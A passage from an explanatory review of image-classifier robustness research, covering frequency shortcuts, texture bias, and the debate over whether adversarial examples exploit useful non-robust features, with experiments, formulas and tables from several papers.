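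They then compared the classes with shortcuts to the rest on several altered versions of ImageNet.

| Test images | Classes with shortcuts, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way | better |
| Photographs with added noise, blur, weather and other corruptions | better |
| Photographs with a one-step adversarial perturbation of up to 4 levels | better |
| Sketches | about the same |
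| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | worse |

Texture could explain this pattern. Corruptions and small perturbations leave much of the texture in place, while paintings and cartoons change it, so the same shortcut helps on some out-of-distribution tests and hurts on others. A benchmark that preserves texture will therefore overstate how well a network generalises. But the comparison is between different classes, and those with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise in photographs, whatever the network has learned about the others.

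The compact convolutional transformer had the most classes with shortcuts but was also the most robust to corruption. It classified 57.7% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 48.9% for the 50-layer ResNet, though both scored about 80% on ordinary images. The team suggests that a shortcut does no harm if the network also learns other features. That is plausible, but the difference in architecture alone could explain the gap.

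Their claim that frequency shortcuts cause ImageNet networks to favour texture over shape has weaker support. Earlier evidence for a texture bias came from pictures that force a choice between conflicting cues, such as the shape of one object and the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and compared networks with people. They found that convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) rely mainly on local shape. The frequency search shows that texture is enough to recognise some classes, which is compatible with networks using local shape most of the time.

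### Enough to recognise a class, but not necessarily what the network uses

A network may be able to recognise a class from a small set of frequencies without normally relying on them. A person might recognise a friend from a silhouette but still look at the face when it is visible. A direct test of reliance would delete that 5% of frequencies and keep the other 95%. If the network still recognised the class, the deleted frequencies would be only one of several clues it could use. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio accept part of this point. The compact convolutional transformer did better on complete images than on filtered ones, even for classes with strong shortcuts, so it was also using other information.

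There is no single set of frequencies to find. Five runs of the search on CIFAR-10 produced maps with different frequencies, but they left similar stripes and lines in the images. Each map is therefore better read as one sample of a visual pattern than as a list of the frequencies the network needs.

The ImageNet search also omits the 2023 method's check for false positives and judges each class by its true positive rate alone. Some images could therefore pass just because the filter makes many pictures look like the same thing. In the earlier experiments, one network kept 94% of container ships when only 1% of frequencies remained, but also labelled 64% of the other pictures as container ships. The only class that passed the 90% threshold in the 18-layer ResNet was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of ordinary window screens and 94% of filtered ones. Window screens are fine, regular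 meshes, and filtering tends to leave regular stripes, so the filter may have helped to create the signal.

Five percent of the frequencies can also hold a lot of information. When Yin and colleagues kept only about 4% of the components, all at low frequencies, a retrained network lost just over five percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. A map containing many low frequencies may keep most of the visible object.

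### When the lowest frequencies are the shortcut

Şirin and colleagues use "low-frequency shortcut" to mean a network's heavy dependence on a few of the lowest frequency components. When they deleted these components from texture datasets and retrained, accuracy rose by up to 10% (the paper's conclusion gives 8%), which suggests that the networks had been relying on an inferior signal. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as something that does well on in-distribution tests, so a signal whose removal raises in-distribution accuracy fits their definition poorly. Şirin and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include features that fit the training set but generalise badly even to similar images.

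The gains persisted under different optimisers, learning rates and other training settings. Deleting a few components raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of four architectures and three texture datasets. The exceptions were two vision transformers on a fabric dataset whose pictures show people wearing the garments. The background and the wearer's body add strong low-frequency signals to these pictures, and the transformers still depended on those signals after the deletion.

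The team also tested on images corrupted with fog, which mostly changes low frequencies; Gaussian blur, which mostly changes high ones; and an elastic distortion that affects both. Corruption cut the accuracy of networks trained on unfiltered texture images by up to 70%, with fog reducing it the most. Deleting the lowest-frequency components raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 40%, but foggy images remained much harder to classify than clear ones because fog also disturbs fine detail.

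Blur and elastic distortion had little effect on networks trained on unfiltered images. When networks were retrained on images with frequency components deleted, their accuracy on blurred and distorted images rose, stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset and the number of components deleted. The retrained networks use fine detail, which represents texture better but is destroyed by blur. Removing a low-frequency shortcut can therefore make a network more vulnerable to blur.

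The order of corruption and filtering also matters. In the main tests, the team corrupted the images and then deleted the low frequencies, which corresponds to fog in front of the camera. When they deleted the low frequencies both before and after adding the fog, accuracy on patches of ground came close to that on clear images. This result has little relevance to real fog, because a camera cannot filter a scene before the fog reaches it.

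On satellite images of land use, a network depended overwhelmingly on the lowest-frequency component, the picture's average brightness, which is the opposite of a faint, high-frequency signal. Removing low frequencies from the satellite images and from a set of galaxy pictures lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised average accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3% to 7%. These cases match the usual definition of a shortcut better than the texture datasets do, because the signal helps on familiar images and hurts on altered ones.

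The team found a similar effect when the source of the images changed. They trained a ResNet on images from the generator Midjourney to detect AI-generated pictures, then tested it on images from another generator, Glide. Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 25%.

The team also tested two large pretrained models, DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images and captions. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained only a final layer to classify patches of ground. Both models depended heavily on the lowest frequencies. Deleting some of these frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5% on ordinary images and 4% on corrupted ones, but lowered CLIP's accuracy significantly. The team interprets this as a sign that CLIP has a stronger low-frequency bias. Another possible cause is that CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures, so images with missing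 frequencies are unlike those it learned from.

DINOv3 was the only one of five pretrained models without the skew. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to its size, 840 million parameters against 86 million for DINOv2, but the two models' training also differed. On tissue images, a specialised model called CONCH reached 82% accuracy, and the 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch had higher accuracy even before any deletion. Hibou-L, also specialised, reached 90%, two points above the ResNet's best result, but it has 300 million parameters to the ResNet's 25 million.

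## Training on adversarial images with changed labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) sorted an image's signals by whether a small adversarial perturbation can reverse them, rather than by frequency as in the frequency search. They built training sets in which only some signals predicted the label, and trained new networks on each. One network learned to classify ordinary photographs even though every label in its training set looks wrong to a person.

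### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions assume two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, say cats and dogs. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful if its correlation with the label is at least $\rho$, for some $\rho$ above zero:

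$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ survives when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" picks the one that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong class. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

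Suppose a feature equals +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can move the feature by at most 0.1, the worst-case correlation is 0.7 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 3, the worst-case correlation is −2.2 and the feature is not robust. Ordinary training treats both cases alike because it rewards only correlation with the label.

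For linear features, the worst case has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that under an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ it equals the ordinary correlation minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \epsilon\, \frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

The numerator is the length of the weight vector $a$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the dataset, so the penalty is large for patterns that vary little from picture to picture. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so fine patterns should be fragile. Goh found this on the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, where the high-frequency patterns were less robust than the low-frequency ones, and also less useful.

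No single pattern in that test was both clearly useful and non-robust, but many weak patterns can add up to a feature that is both. A hundred features that each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, and are independent given the label, sum to a feature with a correlation of about 0.71. The sum is still fragile if the individual features are.

### The robustified set

Ilyas and colleagues could not delete non-robust features directly, because nobody has a list of them. They used an adversarially trained network as a filter instead, on the assumption that it relies mainly on robust features. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, the procedure runs as follows:

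1. Train a 50-layer ResNet adversarially.
2. Record its activations on the frog in the layer just before the output. These are the features that the network uses for its decision.
3. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class.
4. Adjust the pixels of that picture by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its activations are close to the frog's.
5. Store the result under the label "frog", and do the same for every other training picture.

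The starting picture is chosen at random and has no connection with frogs, so any signals in it that are unused by the robust network do not predict the label in the new set. This assumes that adjusting the pixels does not change those signals, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check.

They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary pictures. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with and without an attack. The attack limits are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A limit of 0.5 allows each pixel value to change by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture.

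| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, set made with an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

As a control (last row), Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. Whether ordinary training produces a fragile network therefore depends partly on which signals the training images contain.

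The robustified set transfers only part of the robustness, which drops from 82% to 48%. The new network resisted the attack on 77% of its own training images, 62% of unseen robustified images and 48% of ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute the drop partly to imperfect generalisation and partly to the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the robustified set in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that it still contains non-robust features. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for one trained on the robustified set. This test is harsher than the original study's, which found 48% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25. If every pixel moves by 8 levels, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 1.74, seven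 times that limit. Robustifying a dataset weakens its non-robust signals, but evidently leaves enough of them for a stronger attacker to use.

### A dog relabelled "cat"

The robustified set shows that robustness can come from the data. To show that non-robust features predict the label by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which the visible content of a picture is useless or misleading. Take a photograph of a dog:

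1. Train a 50-layer ResNet on ordinary images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for the photograph, for instance "cat".
3. Run projected gradient descent for 100 steps, this time lowering the network's loss for "cat". The total change may not exceed an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5.
4. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat" and discard the label "dog".
5. Treat every other training picture the same way, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

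The altered photograph looks nearly identical to the original. Its muzzle and ears still indicate a dog, because a change this small cannot hide them, but the features that the attack could reverse now indicate a cat.

In the random-target set ($\hat{D}_{rand}$), the target class is drawn at random from all the classes, so dog shapes appear about equally often under every label, and a new network can learn almost nothing about the labels from visible shape. In the fixed-target set ($\hat{D}_{det}$), the target is always the next class in the list, and the last class wraps round to the first. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, every dog is labelled "frog" and every bird "cat". Visible shape now predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learned to label shapes this way would be wrong on every ordinary picture.

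The table gives the percent accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet consists of nine animal groups that Ilyas and colleagues assembled from ImageNet classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-target set | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Mądry's talk on this work, *Are All Features Created Equal?*, describes a version with only dogs and cats, in which dogs are labeled as cats and cats as dogs. The network trained on these images still classified 78% of ordinary pictures correctly.

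The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally large. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the restricted set, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test pictures have the same proportions. A network could not learn to do this from the labels in the relabelled sets, since the random draw makes all nine labels equally common and the fixed rule moves the dogs to another label. Still, the 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is only about 6 points above that 58%.

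Ilyas and colleagues ran two further checks on CIFAR-10. They first tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The networks scored 55% after random-target training and 44% after fixed-target training, so it is unlikely that the team had just tuned its settings to the original test images. They also rebuilt both training sets with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should not be able to flip non-robust features, and accuracy fell to 25.2% for the random-target set and 5.8% for the fixed-target set.

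The fixed-target networks also show which of two conflicting sets of signals a network relies on more. Ilyas and colleagues tested them on ordinary pictures with the labels shifted by the same rule, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network trained on the original fixed-target set gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so it had relied on the faint perturbations more often than the obvious shapes. A network trained on perturbations from the adversarially trained network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the true label 5.8%.

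That preference probably overstates the role of non-robust features in ordinary training. The attack searches for the change that most strongly indicates the target class, so the altered pictures may contain stronger non-robust features than ordinary photographs do. The experiment shows that such features are enough to classify many pictures, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on them when shape and faint pattern indicate the same class.

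### Why perturbations transfer between networks

If non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained separately should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network should fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-target set made with the 50-layer ResNet and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained each architecture normally and counted how often adversarial images made for the ResNet fooled it.

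The ResNet's adversarial images more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set. This was also true when an attack counted as a success only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label. However, the comparison covers only five architectures, and one that resembles a ResNet might score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data.

Not all adversarial images depend on useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. The MIT team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing other faults in a network will not remove its vulnerability. They wrote that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come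 from such features, or that the dataset alone causes them.

### Do robust features leak into the relabelled sets?

The random-target experiment relies on the visible, robust features no longer predicting the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the target, and that a network might learn from this shift.

Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 toward the new label in every picture, which creates a correlation of 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a network that learned it would classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly. If the labels are instead swapped, as in a fixed-target set, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack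 only raises it to −0.9, so a network that learned it would get ordinary cats and dogs wrong.

To measure the leak, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one per class. Because the features are linear, he could calculate the effect of the worst perturbation exactly and prove that they were robust up to an $\ell_2$ size of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, with only these ten features as input. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after random-target training and 6.81% after fixed-target training.

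The random-target result therefore mixes robust and non-robust signals. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet. But his test used CIFAR-10, where the total is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than his comparison suggests, although guessing alone would give 10 of the 23.5 points. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear one cannot. The control with the adversarially trained network fits this account. Its perturbations should contain few non-robust features, yet the random-target set made from them still gave 25.2%.

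The score of 6.81% on the fixed-target set is below chance, so Goh found no leakage there. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set. The lower figure of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% that non-robust features predict the label.

The fixed-target set also helps with a flaw that Goh found in the definition. Mixing a robust feature that has a correlation of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1 equally with an unrelated, useless feature that has a penalty of 3 gives, after rescaling, a correlation of about 0.57 and a penalty of about 2.1. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust half is predictive. If all the networks' non-robust features were such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless half, and a network trained on the fixed-target set would associate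 the robust half with the wrong class and fail on ordinary pictures. The network actually trained on this set reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so at least some of the features must be predictive and fragile in themselves. Goh accepted that the experiment separates the two cases, but said that a definition that does so was still missing.

### Is the new network just copying the old one?

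*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers a different interpretation. The perturbations were made using a trained network, so the relabelled pictures carry information about that network. A new network trained on them may be recovering the first network, as in distillation, a technique that trains one model to imitate another.

Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from mislabeled ones even without any perturbation. He trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, and it then classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He had it label the 50,000 training pictures and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these pictures scored 49.7% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 43.7% for the network trained on the fixed-target set.

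In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, and 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that their results hold even when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the old one's weights. They argued that it must be learning the same features, as they had claimed. If the first network's perturbations exploited patterns that don't help classify ordinary pictures, the new network would have learned those patterns and done badly on the test. They gave the same explanation for Wallace's results from training on a network's mistakes. A half-trained network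 may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a "frog". A new network can learn from that error that green suggests "frog", which is often right.

Their reply is sound on whether the features are predictive, because the test pictures and their labels are real. Wallace's experiment shows that wrong labels can teach a network visible, robust features such as a green background, so a training set that looks mislabelled does not prove that the network learned something invisible. But his mechanism requires labels that a network chose to suit the unaltered pictures. In the fixed-target set, a rule assigns the new label from the true class, regardless of whether a particular dog looks a little like a frog. Only the perturbation can connect the picture to the new label in a way that helps on the test.

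Wallace also trained a small network on 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A new network trained only on the first network's adversarial examples classified 23 of the original points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no general pattern to learn, so the new network had recovered part of the first one's arbitrary boundary. Engstrom and colleagues answered that a few points can determine a simple classifier but not a deep network, which is far too flexible. They also noted that the distillation account cannot explain why a new network learns from ordinary perturbations but not from Nakkiran's.

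### A repetition on medical images

Crawford and colleagues later reproduced the central finding. They rebuilt all four CIFAR-10 sets, and networks trained on the two relabelled ones again classified ordinary pictures well above chance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) studied the same question on five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection, which covers tissue slides, X-rays, CT slices, ultrasound and retinal scans.

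The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used a wide 16-layer ResNet throughout. For each task, they trained an ordinary network and altered every training image it classified correctly so that the network assigned the image a random target label instead. They then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also trained a third network adversarially, to see how well a network performs when it relies mainly on robust features. Because some classes were much larger than others, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

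On PathMNIST, a tissue-slide task, the network trained on relabelled images scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST it scored 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also scored above chance on the other three tasks.

The team then tested the networks on images with corruptions such as noise, blur, changed contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for two of the tasks.

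| Task and test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55 | 76.08 |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), ordinary | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72 | 60.90 |

The ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained one on familiar images but much worse on corrupted ones. On most tasks, the networks trained on relabelled images also fell to slightly above chance on corrupted images. In these cases, the non-robust features behave like shortcuts by the usual definition. PneumoniaMNIST is an exception, because the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted X-rays and the network trained on relabelled images still did well on them.

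Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, the design in which Goh found leakage, so some of the 59.24% may come from robust features. A fixed-target version would have settled this. The corrupted images also favour adversarial training, because noise, blur and compression alter the faint detail that such training teaches a network to ignore. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap, or test images from other hospitals or scanners. The results give good reason to distrust faint features when image quality varies, but they do not show how well those features work when a classifier is used in a new clinic.

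## Perturbations that carry no reusable feature

An ordinary attack adds a feature to an image that also helps classify other images. Nakkiran built non-transferable perturbations to test whether an attack must do this.

### An attack that fools only one network

Suppose an attack has to make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer. Blue is a predictive feature of planes, so a second network will probably respond to it too.

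To keep such features out, Nakkiran trained ten more 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 alongside the network $f$ that he wanted to fool. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

The first term is small when $f$ predicts the target class, "plane", and the second is small when the ten other networks $f_i$ still predict the true class, "dog". Making the picture bluer would push the other networks towards "plane" and raise the second term, so the attack has to use some other change. The attack otherwise works like projected gradient descent, with the same limits on the size of the change.

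Nakkiran then tested the altered pictures on a newly trained network that was not among the ten, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how often the network trained on the relabelled pictures gave ordinary test pictures their true label and how often it gave them the shifted label.

| Limit and attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | True label | Shifted label |
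|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255, ordinary | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$ of 8/255, with ensemble | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| $\ell_2$ of 2.5, ordinary | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| $\ell_2$ of 2.5, with ensemble | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

An accuracy of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned to associate the visible shapes with their wrong labels, so it called dogs "frogs", and it learned nothing from the perturbations that favored the correct labels.

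Crawford and colleagues repeated the test with random targets. Networks trained on the ensemble-based perturbations scored 11.3%, close to chance, against 62.0% with ordinary perturbations. In the fixed-target version, the scores were 7.8% and 33.4%. The perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that predicts the target class. They may still contain signs of the original class, because the second term in the loss also rewards strengthening those.

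The results for ordinary attacks in Nakkiran's table also qualify an earlier finding. The original fixed-target network relied more on the faint signals than on the visible shapes, but under Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ attack the reverse was true. He used 10 attack steps on an 18-layer network, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps on a 50-layer one. How strongly a network relies on the faint signals evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

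Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, described two possible worlds, one where adversarial examples exploit quirks of a network that do not help classify new pictures, and one where they reverse features that do. The team accepted Nakkiran's conclusion that both kinds of example exist. It also added his perturbations to its plot of how well networks learn from a relabelled set against how well the attack transfers, and they fitted the trend.

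### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's second demonstration uses data that contain no fragile signal. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (pixel value 1) or all black (−1). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. Averaging the pixels separates the two classes even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9.

An 18-layer ResNet was trained on 10,000 noisy pictures of black or white squares, some of them wrongly labelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel, a little over one brightness level in 255, then flipped its prediction on almost every test picture. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit a wrongly labelled white square, a network has to output "black" for a picture that differs from its neighbours only in noise, so its output must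 change sharply over tiny distances.

Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that networks trained on these squares are not vulnerable without label noise or overfitting, and took this as further evidence that the data matter. The data do matter, but wrong labels are a fault in a training sample and don't help classify new squares. The example shows that overfitting is enough to create vulnerability, but it can't show how much of the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs arises this way.

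Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features under it. The definition accepts any function of the image, including one that gives +1 for white squares and −1 for black ones but reverses its answer if any pixel lies outside the range that the noise can reach. No picture in the data has such a pixel, so this function is exactly as useful as the averaging rule. But a CIFAR-sized picture has 3,072 pixel values, and at least one nearly always lies within 0.001 of the edge of the range. Moving that value past the edge reverses the function's answer, so the function is a useful, non-robust feature, though no one would expect a network to learn it.

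Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this objection in their reply to Nakkiran, though they told Goh that they left a more precise framework to future research. The objection is sound, but it weakens the relabelling experiments less, because they test signals that a trained network uses and that help to classify real photographs.

### How often ordinary attacks find such perturbations

Nakkiran had to search for his perturbations deliberately, but Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack produces similar ones. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged the four outputs. They measured how far the perturbation moved this average using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, then divided the result by the typical distance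 between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

A score of 1 means that the four networks' responses to the altered dog differ from their responses to the original as much as their responses to a real cat would. A score near 0 means that their responses barely change, and Crawford and colleagues call such a sample an adversarial bug. The table shows what percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10. Its middle column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

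| Largest change per pixel, in levels of 255 | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 27.8 | |
| 3 | 39.6 | 16.2 | |
| 5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16 | | | 24.5 |
| 32 | | | 3.5 |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful perturbations. But with a limit of one level, the attack only cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, so the 64.3% describes a minority of pictures. At 8 levels, a common limit in robustness tests, nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network moved features that the other four networks shared, so the feature explanation holds for most standard attacks at that strength. After adversarial training, an attacker needs larger changes to find bugs and even larger ones to reverse the shared features.

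Sharpness-aware training seems to remove only the bugs. It raised accuracy under a one-level attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but the average $\ell_2$ change needed to move the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

The two kinds of sample also react differently to small changes in the picture. Crawford and colleagues took samples made with a 16-level attack and applied the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network went back to the correct label for 85.7% of them, so bugs of this kind depend on the exact arrangement of the pixels.

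The metric relies on the assumption that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. If only one network learned a signal that truly predicts the label, an attack on that signal would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot, and that the two kinds of sample probably lie on a continuous scale.

### Whether non-robust features help other kinds of training

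In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accepted that non-robust features help a network trained with labels. They tested whether these features also help under three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

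For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a non-robust set using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for robustifying pictures, but with an ordinary classifier as the filter and a limit of 0.5 on the $\ell_2$ size of each change. They trained a network on this set with each method, then fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using the stored labels. They tested the result on ordinary pictures and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary pictures.

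Li and colleagues built a robust set in the same way from an adversarially trained classifier. They call a feature truly useful only if it works for every method, so they report the lowest ratio among the four methods, one of which is training with labels. This ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. A method that reaches 80% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures would reach about 25% at a ratio of 0.307, which is poor but still above guessing.

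They also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. The table gives the accuracy in percent of each method after training on them.

| Source of the features | Training with labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Each set of non-robust features worked best for the training method it came from, although the masked-image features were almost as useful to contrastive learning. Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

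The comparison favours the robust set, however. Li and colleagues placed no limit on how much they changed the robust pictures, which visibly show the class they are labelled with. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains almost nothing by recording patterns as faint as those in the non-robust set, and it trains without labels that would reward it for doing so. A low score may therefore mean that these methods ignore the signal rather than that the signal is useless.

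Some of the failure to transfer also came from how the team designed the attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simpler one, which pushed the network's output away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute. Whatever self-supervised networks do with the faint patterns, a network trained with labels can still use them to predict the labels of unseen photographs, and whether that makes them "real" depends on the definition.

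Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robustified images resisted few attacks when tested with a stronger set than the original study had used. The worst of the four methods kept an accuracy of only 0.23%. The team inferred that data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Another reason is that robustified images still contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues found. When they attacked a network trained on such images with a limit of 8 levels, over 90% of the successful attacks moved features shared with other networks, so bugs can explain few of them in this case.

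Non-robust features might also cause errors on images that nobody has attacked. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds ordinary test images that adversarially trained networks classify better than standard networks do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. Some such images would exist in any case, because any two networks err on different images, so the claim depends on the experiments that tie those errors to particular features.

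### Faint parts of visible patterns

If a faint signal predicts the label, it may still be part of something that people can see. Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as noise-like patterns that people generally can't recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many of them only look that way when isolated. They distinguish three types:

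- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small details of those same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

To test for Type B, they trained 50-layer ResNets on random-target and fixed-target sets to make the networks rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified CIFAR-10 images, in which only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only Type C features should fail, because the quirks it relies on are no longer linked to the label. A network that had learned Type B features could succeed, because the visible pattern's small details come with it.

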